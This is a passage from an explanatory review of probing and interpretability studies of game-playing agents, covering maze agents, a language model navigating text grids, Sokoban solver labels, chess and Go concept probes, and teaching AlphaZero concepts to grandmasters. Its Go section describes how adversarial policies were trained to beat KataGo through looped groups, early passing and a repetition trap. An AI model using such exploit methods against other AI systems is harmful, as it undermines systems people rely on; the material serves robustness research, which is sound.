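where σ is the same function that turned the scores of the yes/no probes on AlphaZero into numbers between 0 and 1. If the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training never required consistency between objects that the agent hadn't met together, so this is good evidence that agents carry stable preferences into new mazes. It says less about how an agent chooses in one particular maze, because averaging over 100 runs hides effects of distance like those that Mini and colleagues found.

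Shape influenced these preferences more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow-gem result, so we can't assume that one agent's bias will appear in another. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. Someone who looks only at an agent's latest reward function could miss a goal it learned earlier.

### A language model on a grid

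Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They described the grid in text, named the goal square, and asked the model to reach it in as few steps as possible, giving one move at a time. They used fully visible grids because language models, including GPT-5.1-Thinking, moved badly when part of the grid was hidden.

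One study used A\* search to find the optimal moves on grids from 7×7 to 15×15, counting a move as correct if it lay on any shortest path. On open grids, all of the agent's moves were optimal. On the densest grids, which are mazes without loops, 66.6% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

A wrong move could mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing the goal but represents the grid incorrectly. Suppose the agent is on c3 of an open grid and the goal is on f3, in the same row. The only optimal move is "right", so "up" is an error. But if the model represents the goal as being on f4, one square off, "up" is as good a first move as "right", because the shortest route to f4 takes three steps right and one step up, in any order.

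To see how often this happens, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on the activations just before the model starts to reason. Given a square's coordinates, the probe predicts whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A nonlinear probe was about 70% accurate overall and 75.7% accurate on 11×11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. It often missed walls, but its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares off. The researchers then reran the optimal-move calculation on the decoded map.

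| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of true-grid errors that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues infer that a substantial share of the errors comes from an inaccurate map and so isn't evidence of a lack of goal-directedness.

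The table also gives a reason to doubt that the model acts on the decoded map. If it did, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the true grid, but they fit it worse at every size, with an average of 82.5% compared with 86.9%. The researchers suggest that this is because the probe's picture is blurred and they reduced it to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid. But more candidates allow more moves to count as optimal, so some improvement was inevitable.

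The 57.9% also needs a baseline. We could replace each of the model's errors with a random wrong move and count how often that move would be optimal on the decoded map. Chance matches should be more common on open grids, where two of the four directions are often optimal, than in a maze with a single route. The observed share was highest on fairly open grids (88.4%) and lowest on the densest ones (37.4%), where the model makes most of its errors.

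Interventions haven't confirmed that the model uses the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal, then patched activations from the edited grid into the original run. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the last token before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and doing so at the last token is close to copying in the answer, so neither result shows whether the map that the probe read affected the move.

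They also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves, using the moves it actually made as labels. The probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because knowing the rough direction of the goal is enough to guess several moves. Predicting the moves from the decoded positions of the agent and goal would be a fairer comparison.

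To test whether the model pursues only the stated goal, Arghal and colleagues built grids containing a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed the key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time.

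The paper conjectures that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. But the published prompt for these grids explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, so the prompt may itself draw the model towards the key. Running the same grids with a prompt that calls the K square ordinary floor would separate the two explanations.

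## Several best moves and imperfect agents

An agent is on an open grid, and its goal is three squares to the right and two up. Every shortest path has three moves right and two moves up in some order, so there are 5!/(3!·2!) = 10 of them. Six start with a move right and four with a move up. Say the agent always takes the shortest path that goes right three times and then up twice. If we label the starting position with the first move of a random shortest path, the agent's first move matches the label 60% of the time. Its whole path matches the random path only 10% of the time.

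The agent has made no mistake. A probe that predicts its next move perfectly would also score 60% against these labels, and no probe could do better on average, because the network contains no information about the solver's random choice. If the solver breaks ties by a fixed rule instead, agreement depends on the rule. A solver that chooses "up" in a tie would never match this agent's first move, while one that chooses "right" always would. Low agreement with a single solver path therefore isn't evidence against the agent or the probe.

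If a Sokoban solution includes three walks between pushes, and each walk has 10 equally short routes, the same pushes give 1,000 equally short solutions. Labels for box pushes avoid these ties between routes, but not the ties that arise when the agent can move two boxes in either order.

### Labels that allow for ties

Write V*(s) for the best return available from position s, and Q*(s,a) for the best return after making move a there. We can label the position with every best move instead of one:

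O(s) = {a : Q*(s,a) = V*(s)}

Arghal and colleagues did this with shortest paths, and Garrido Merchán did it with exact values in two-player games.

Set labels are easier to satisfy. At the start of our grid, two of the four moves are correct, so random guessing scores 50%. The set also doesn't show which path the agent will take, so a probe trained on it can't test a claim about the agent's plan. In a two-player game, moves with equal exact values can still differ in practice. Anderson and colleagues note that one of two drawing moves may set the opponent a harder problem and so win more often. Training on game results can reward a network for telling those two moves apart, although the label treats them as the same.

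A finer label gives each move its loss:

loss(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The loss is zero for a best move and negative for any other. If each step on our grid has a reward of −0.1, moving right or up has a loss of 0, and moving left or down has a loss of −0.2 because it adds two steps to the route. In a chess endgame, turning a win into a draw has a loss of −1 and turning a win into a defeat −2, but Anderson and colleagues count both simply as blunders.

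Loss labels take more computation, because the solver has to evaluate every legal move instead of finding one solution. They are also calculated for perfect play after the move. A push that begins the best solution has zero loss, but an imperfect agent might usually fail to complete that solution and succeed with a slightly longer one, which would then be the better choice for that agent. We could estimate how good each move is for the agent by letting it play on from there, but the labels would then depend on the agent as well as the solver.

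The simplest approach is to keep only positions with one best move, as chess puzzles do, but these positions are not typical. On an empty 10×10 grid, only 18 of the 99 possible starting squares have a single best move. They are the squares in the goal's row or column, where the agent just has to go straight. On the grids that Arghal and colleagues used, the filter would instead leave mostly harder positions. It would keep every position in the mazes without loops, where the language model did worst, and discard most positions on the open grids, where all the model's moves were optimal. The filter would therefore lower the model's measured accuracy.

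Anderson and colleagues provide a way to estimate the size of this bias in chess. Endgame positions with exactly one move that preserves the result are common in their data, and a simple model roughly fits the blunder rates. If a position has n legal moves, b of them mistakes, and a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular mistake, then

P(blunder) = b / (c(n − b) + b)

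The best fit was c ≈ 15 for online amateurs and c ≈ 100 for top tournament players. In a position with 20 legal moves, the model predicts that the amateurs blunder 6% of the time if 10 of the moves are mistakes and 56% of the time if 19 are. For the top players, it predicts 1% and 16%. The model doesn't account for how obvious a move is, and the only good move is sometimes easy to find, as with a forced recapture. But an error rate measured only on positions with one best move could still be several times the rate in ordinary play.

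### A solver with a different objective

A solver can also disagree with a good agent because it optimises something else. A\* finds the Sokoban solution with the fewest steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent on a different quantity. Besides the rewards of 1 per box and 10 for finishing, and the penalty of 0.1 per step, the agent loses 1 for pushing a box off a target. Each reward also shrinks by a factor of 0.97 for every step the agent has to wait for it, so a solution that takes T steps has the return

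G = Σ 0.97^(t−1) r_t, summed over t = 1 to T

where r_t is the reward at step t. Suppose a level has two solutions. One takes 20 steps and places the boxes at steps 17, 18, 19 and 20. The other takes 21 steps and places them at steps 3, 6, 9 and 21.

| Part of the return | 20-step solution | 21-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Step penalties | −1.52 | −1.58 |
| Placing four boxes | 2.35 | 3.13 |
| Finishing | 5.61 | 5.44 |
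| Total | 6.4 | 7.0 |

The longer solution earns the agent more reward, and would do so even if the last box weren't placed until step 23. The agent's first push would still count as a mistake under A\* labels.

The discount alone causes this conflict. Without it, a solution that starts with no box on a target earns a net 4 for the boxes, because every removal cancels an earlier placement. It also earns 10 for finishing and loses 0.1 on each of its T steps. The total is 14 − 0.1T, so the shortest solution would always be best.

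We could remove the mismatch by solving for the discounted reward. A Boxoban level has at most 64 floor squares, so the agent and four boxes have at most about 38 million arrangements, and interior walls reduce this number a lot. A program could work backwards through the arrangements, as programs do for chess endgames, and calculate Q* for every move. This would take more computing than finding one short solution, but it would also give loss labels.

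These labels matter because the agent does sometimes place boxes too early. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. In the failed attempts, it put its first box on a target about four steps earlier, often blocking the rest of the level. An early placement that A\* would not have made may therefore be good play under the discount or a fatal mistake. The loss separates the two cases. In our example, the early placement has zero loss if no better solution exists, while the first move of the 20-step solution has a loss of about −0.6. A push that makes the level unsolvable has a loss of nearly the whole return or more.

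### Agents that fail often

The same agent solves about 77% of the medium levels. On the other 23%, it can't have carried out the solver's complete plan. Even on levels it solves, its plan may differ from the solver's. It sometimes paces before its first push. In one published case, it solved a level with and without extra thinking time, but the extra time made it start with a different box and then backtrack.

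Ties and errors can also occur together. On the level with two equally good routes, where the agent took three steps right and then came back, the set label includes the three steps out but not the three steps back. If the agent's plan changed at the turning point, a probe that read the plan correctly would agree with the solver before the turn and disagree after it, because the new plan was a mistake.

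This agent leaves many levels unfinished, so we can see that it is imperfect. But a strong agent may make mistakes so rarely in ordinary play that nobody knows to look for them.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, used KataGo's own network to predict the replies, and learned only from its own moves. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million search steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary is a weak Go player in general and loses to amateurs.

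It wins by luring KataGo into building a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, then surrounding and capturing the group. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved the group until move 189, with moves they judged simple enough for someone who had played for a few months. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and fell sharply only shortly before the capture, often one move before.

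To study the misjudgement, Wang and colleagues built pairs of boards, one with a complete loop and one without, that differed only in the colour of one or two stones or in the position of a single stone, moved by one point. By their analysis, the change left the best moves, the liberties and the safety of every group the same, and altered the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Two channels in layer 26 of the network also differed across the whole board, but showed no unusual difference between two boards on which the loop was already broken. Training KataGo on looped positions changed these channels too. The evidence comes from a handful of positions, and the researchers didn't edit the channels, so the channels may reflect an error that begins in earlier layers.

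In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) conclude from later attacks that the best Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. But the two channels suggest that the network does respond to the loop, so the program may detect the shape and misjudge whether the group is safe. Lost games can't show which explanation is right, but probes might.

The weakness has also been hard to remove. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from looped positions, and later versions almost always beat the original adversary. Retrained adversaries then beat those versions:

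- Against the version from December 2023, one won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps and, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, 27% when it used 65,536.
- Against a version from May 2024, which had also trained on the newer attacks, another won 56% at 65,536 steps.

Tseng and colleagues tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, but the final defender, at 65,536 steps, still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker. They also replaced the network's convolutional layers with a transformer, and it had the same weakness. They suspect that training only through self-play is the cause.

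A new attack on KataGo shows that representing the rules correctly doesn't guarantee good play. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where it would normally recapture one. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's groups survives. The adversary won 91% of games this way when KataGo used 512 search steps. KataGo's input already marks the moves that this rule forbids, so a probe for forbidden moves would score perfectly. But the input marks them only for the current board, and to avoid the trap KataGo must work out what the rule will forbid two moves later.

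A strong engine can mislabel looped Go positions, because its preferred move may lose. More search often helps, and in eight of ten positions that the researchers studied, 500,000 search steps were enough to find a winning move. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million steps per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion steps. A second engine is not a fully independent check either, because a Go expert on the team used the same trick to beat Leela Zero. A Go expert identified the losing moves, so those labels are not formally proven, although the captures that followed support them.

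The scoring rules also affect the label. An earlier adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too soon. Once both players had passed, the game was scored under Tromp–Taylor rules, which leave every stone on the board when counting points. Human players normally remove stones that can't survive before they count, so a program that labelled the final board of the published example by human conventions would mark KataGo as the winner. The loss is still real, because KataGo was trained under Tromp–Taylor rules.

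### Testing probes where the agent and the solver differ

When an agent usually plays well, probes for its next move and for the best move are hard to tell apart, as with the two Sokoban labels. To separate them, we should score probes on the positions where the agent's move π(s) is not among the best moves:

D = {s : π(s) is not in O(s)}

Using the full set O(s) prevents ties between best moves from counting as disagreements in D. If we compared the agent with one random shortest path instead, our perfect agent on the open grid would appear to disagree with the solver 40% of the time.

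The score over all positions can hide the difference. Consider N positions that each have one best move. Outside D the two labels are identical, so a probe scores the same against both. Therefore

accuracy on agent's moves − accuracy on solver's moves = (|D| / N) × (the same difference within D)

Suppose the agent errs in 100 of 1,000 positions, and a probe is 92% accurate on the agent's moves and 86% accurate on the solver's. The two scores can differ only within D, which contains a tenth of the positions, so the six-point gap overall is a 60-point gap within D, such as 70% against 10%. The probe is therefore decoding the agent's choice, including its mistakes.

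| Within D, the probe usually predicts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent's move | It reads the agent's choice |
| The solver's move | The network holds a better move than the one it plays, provided that a probe on the raw board does clearly worse |
| Neither | Its overall score came mainly from positions where good play and the agent's play coincide |

The choice of training positions changes what a probe can show. If a probe is trained only on positions where the agent plays a best move, the two labels agree, so training doesn't favor either one. Testing the probe on D shows which label it learned, but not whether the other is also present in the agent. That requires a separate probe for each label, trained on data that includes disagreements and tested on disagreements held out from training.

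Strong agents make few mistakes, so D may be small. In the four-piece chess endings that Haque and colleagues checked, the strong Leela network's policy gives a D of about 47,000 positions, and adding 400 search simulations cuts it to about 700.

D is also a biased sample, because it contains only positions that the agent got wrong. Even if a probe can't find the solver's move in D, the network may still represent the best move in positions that it plays correctly. Comparing D with correctly played positions of similar difficulty, such as those with the same solution length and number of legal moves, would reduce this problem. Leaving out positions where the agent was almost undecided would also help, since a small change could have reversed its choice.

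In Go, no solver can list the mistakes, and random positions from ordinary games would rarely contain a loop, so a researcher could use positions from the adversary's games instead. In the games Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's losing move came about six to eight moves before the capture on average, depending on how much it searched. Between that move and the capture, the group was already lost, but KataGo often still estimated that it was likely to win. A researcher could use local search to label each group as safe or lost, train a probe on ordinary groups, and test it on these positions. If the probe correctly classified the loop as lost, the error would lie in how KataGo uses that information. If it classified the loop as safe, the network probably misjudges the group, though a probe trained on ordinary groups might also fail to transfer to this unusual shape.

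## Strategic concepts that no rule defines

Best play determines whether a group of stones in Go survives, even when the search needed to find out is too long to run. Go players also call some groups thick, which roughly means that they are strong and influence the area around them. Search cannot settle whether a group is thick, because players have no agreed test for thickness.

| Concept | What would settle it |
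|---|---|
| Check | The rules, applied to the current position |
| Working ladder | The rules, applied along a nearly forced line of moves |
| Zugzwang | The exact values of two positions |
| Initiative, thickness, a good bishop | Nothing that players agree on |

A chess player is in zugzwang if they would do better to pass, but the rules force them to move. Let s be the position and s̄ the same position with the other player to move. If v is the exact value for the player to move, that player is in zugzwang when

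−v(s̄) > v(s)

Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on e7. If it is Black's turn, the black king has to step aside and White wins, so v(s) = −1. If it is White's turn, Black can hold the draw, so v(s̄) = 0. Since 0 > −1, Black is in zugzwang. We can run this test on small endings with a tablebase. With more pieces on the board, the definition still applies, but we would have to rely on engine estimates of the two values.

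A player has the initiative when their threats force the opponent to keep responding, and a good bishop is one that its own pawns don't obstruct. Neither description specifies how many threats give a player the initiative or how much obstruction makes a bishop bad.

### What a partial definition measures

The obvious formula for a good bishop counts the player's own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, where fewer is better. McGrath and colleagues included this count among their chess concepts, and their probes predicted it poorly even at the best layer and training step. This doesn't show that AlphaZero misjudges bishops, because the penalty on the probes' weights may have kept them from finding the count, as it may have done for other pawn concepts. AlphaZero may also judge a bishop by something else, such as the squares it can reach. A bishop in front of its own pawns can be very active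 even if many of them stand on squares of its colour, but the formula would still rate it as bad.

A programmer could keep adding exceptions, for such bishops and then for others, and each would bring the formula closer to players' judgements in the cases the programmer had thought of. But nobody could measure how far the formula still was from the concept, because that would take correct labels for the concept, which the formula was supposed to provide. A probe's score for good bishops is therefore evidence only about the formula, as with Stockfish's king-safety term. By contrast, a programmer who approximated zugzwang with a rule about having few legal moves could use a tablebase to count the rule's errors.

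### Words from Go commentary

Researchers can identify strategic concepts by the words players use instead of writing a formula. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. They kept the 9,524 games played on full-size boards, which had 458,182 comments with a median length of 14 words. They then recorded which of 30 common Go terms each comment contained.

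They then ran the positions through two networks, one trained to imitate human games and one, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict whether the comment on a position contained a given term. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment has the term above a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the best layer's score for some of the terms.

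| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Fixed local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Thickness | Strength of a group | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
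| Shape | Quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than 60 ordinary control words, and they were easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Some of what the networks learned is therefore related to when reviewers use these words.

One control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words accompany particular Go concepts. The terms at the top of the table have a similar problem, because they mostly come up in the opening. A probe could probably get much of its score on "fuseki" by detecting that the board is nearly empty. We could measure how much by comparing each position only with others from the same stage of the game.

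The labels are biased because reviewers write what a student needs to hear. They often don't mention an obvious threat to capture, since both players can see it, and they discuss things that never happened in the game. Some terms also have everyday meanings. For example, "me" is another word for an eye (an empty space that one side's stones surround), but a reviewer who writes it usually means themselves.

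A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a concept is present in 30% of positions, and that reviewers mention it in 10% of those and in 2% of the others. The concept is then present in about 68% of the positions where the word appears and 28% of those where it doesn't. A probe that detected the concept perfectly would score only

AUC = ½ + ½ (0.68 − 0.28) = 0.70

Tomlin and colleagues' own data suggest that the real labels are about this noisy. They wrote rules for four patterns, which were cuts, eyes, ladders and walls (lines of at least four adjacent stones of one colour). Probes for these patterns had an average AUC of 0.96 on one network and 0.98 on the other, with ladders by far the hardest. Three of the four are also on the list of 30 terms, and the probes for those words scored between 0.64 and 0.74, although the patterns themselves are easy to detect from the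 networks' activations.

The scores for "wall" are 0.70 and 0.74, the same as for "thickness". The networks could represent thickness as clearly as walls, and the score could be low because of the reviewers' habits. Or the networks could represent thickness badly, and the probe could be relying on visible features that tend to accompany the word. For walls, we can use the rule to choose between these explanations. We can't do this for vague concepts such as sente and influence, because Tomlin and colleagues didn't attempt rules for them.

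The two networks' scores for the words correlate at 0.97, even though the networks differ in training, design and input. This suggests that the scores depend more on the words and the comments than on what either network learned.

### Naming features after the fact

Researchers can also look for patterns in the activations without any labels and name them afterwards. McGrath and colleagues did this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as a product:

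Z ≈ W F

Each row of Z holds one square's activations in one position. F contains a few recurring patterns of activation, and W records how strongly each pattern is present on each square. No entry can be negative, so patterns cannot cancel each other out. Drawing one column of W on the board shows where its pattern occurs.

One study found factors related to move selection. Its analysis of the activations also supported its finding from probes that the network works out possible moves over several layers. A rules program can check a factor of this kind by listing the squares the player can move to. No program could check a factor named "initiative", so the name would rest on how the example boards looked to the person who chose it.

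In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder, which imitates part of a network using a few active features at a time, on two layers of MAIA-3, a network that predicts human moves. To avoid choosing flattering examples, they described the first 20 features from each layer, using the positions and squares that activate each feature most. Feature order is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample.

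They marked at least six of the 40 features as not interpretable and another as not fully interpretable. The rest have descriptions such as "enemy knight pinned by the active player's bishop". This success rate is high, but it applies only to these two layers, which Monroe and colleagues chose partly because early investigations suggested they were the most interpretable.

An annotator can easily find a description that fits a handful of examples. Suppose an annotator looks at ten positions and considers 200 unrelated descriptions, each true of half of all positions. The chance that at least one fits all ten is about 18%. If the annotator accepts one exception and adds the word "usually", the chance rises to about 88%. These figures exaggerate the danger, because real descriptions overlap and many are true of far fewer positions. But several of the published descriptions allow exceptions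 or alternatives. One feature marks "usually a square controlled by the active player's bishop", and another marks either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn.

The strongest examples also don't show how often a feature is inactive when its concept is present. The BT4 feature named for an enemy queen threatening checkmate missed most of the cases that fitted its name. A program could test many of the MAIA-3 descriptions the same way, including the one for squares where a knight can give check. It couldn't test "bishop on a strong diagonal" or "vulnerable king in the corner" unless someone first defined "strong" and "vulnerable". To test those descriptions, a second person would need to predict where the feature is active on new positions. Monroe and colleagues report neither a second annotator nor an intervention on the features, and they call their interpretability results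 preliminary.

### Teaching grandmasters

A concept doesn't need a name if someone can learn it from examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players might not know, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line and several worse ones. If z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and a worse line, the concept is the vector v that solves

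minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, has the same effect as the penalty on the AlphaZero probes. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, since v = 0 would otherwise satisfy it.) For a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Other positions whose lines satisfy the same constraints become examples of the concept, which the researchers call prototypes.

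Two filters removed most of the vectors:

- **Teachability.** The student was the latest training version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to copy the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. A second student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games served as a control. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
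- **Novelty.** The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, once using positions from human games and once using positions from its own games. They kept a concept only if its own games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

The novelty filter is biased because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It also compares samples of games, so a concept could pass because grandmasters rarely reach the positions where it applies, even if they would understand it immediately.

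All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw concept labels for the puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
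| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant with that larger error, but a simpler test that counts only rises and falls gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11. All four players improved, but if each were equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. Almost half of the total gain came from the first grandmaster.

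The larger problem is that the paper describes no control group. By the final phase, the grandmasters had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which AlphaZero's answer was often a surprising, quiet move, so they might have scored better simply by distrusting their first idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such experienced players are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for non-obvious moves. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

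The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is a weaker standard than a solver's answer. A grandmaster who found a different but equally good move would have scored zero for it. In some cases, another strong engine could test the reasoning behind a move. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black's pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. According to Schut and colleagues, a later queen sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it is not. Evaluating both positions with the other engine would show whether the detour matters.

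It is harder to tell what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that even their examples may not make this clear, so they built a graph of links between the new concepts and familiar ones. In this graph, the concept behind the g5 puzzle has a positive link to Stockfish's space term and a negative link from it. They explain the positive link by saying that the plan gains space, and the negative link by saying that space is easier to gain when a player has little. Both explanations are plausible, but because links of either sign can be explained this way, the graph is weak evidence about what the concept means.

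### Checks that work without a label

If a description captures a concept, it should help people predict moves that they would otherwise get wrong. We could give one group a written description of an AlphaZero concept and compare its predictions with those of a group without the description, using new prototypes (positions that exemplify the concept). People could still predict correctly by relying on something that merely accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that testing on new positions doesn't remove such a confounder, because it carries over to them. Different descriptions can also lead to the same move, so the most useful positions are those where rival descriptions lead to different moves.

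Changing a concept vector and watching the network's moves shows whether the vector affects play, but not whether it represents the concept it's named after. When researchers erased a piece from a network's internal board, the rules determined which moves should follow. No program can list the moves that should follow from adding a vector for initiative. Editing the position instead is no easier, because changing one concept can change another, even when the rules define both. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen shields its king from an attacking piece, so moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check.

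**Agreement between raters.** If strong players independently label the same positions, we can measure how far they share a concept. The usual statistic corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two raters agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater reports "White has the initiative" in 20% of positions, and they agree in 80%. They would agree by chance in 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of positions, so κ is 0.375. We could use κ to judge how much accuracy we can reasonably expect from a probe, but neither Tomlin and colleagues nor Monroe and colleagues report it. Even if raters agreed closely, the concept might not help anyone play well, because strong players learn from similar books and can share a mistake. We also can't measure agreement on AlphaZero's new concepts until people have learned them.

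**Transfer to another player.** Successful teaching shows that the examples contain something learnable, but not that they contain a single idea. In Schut and colleagues' study, student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than those trained on random positions, so part of the lesson was general. A better experiment with people would teach each grandmaster one of two sets of concepts and test both sets afterwards, while other grandmasters learned the other set. If scores rose equally on the untaught concepts, the players would have learned to expect AlphaZero's style of move. If scores rose mostly on the taught concepts, the case for specific concepts would be much stronger, even if nobody could put them into words.
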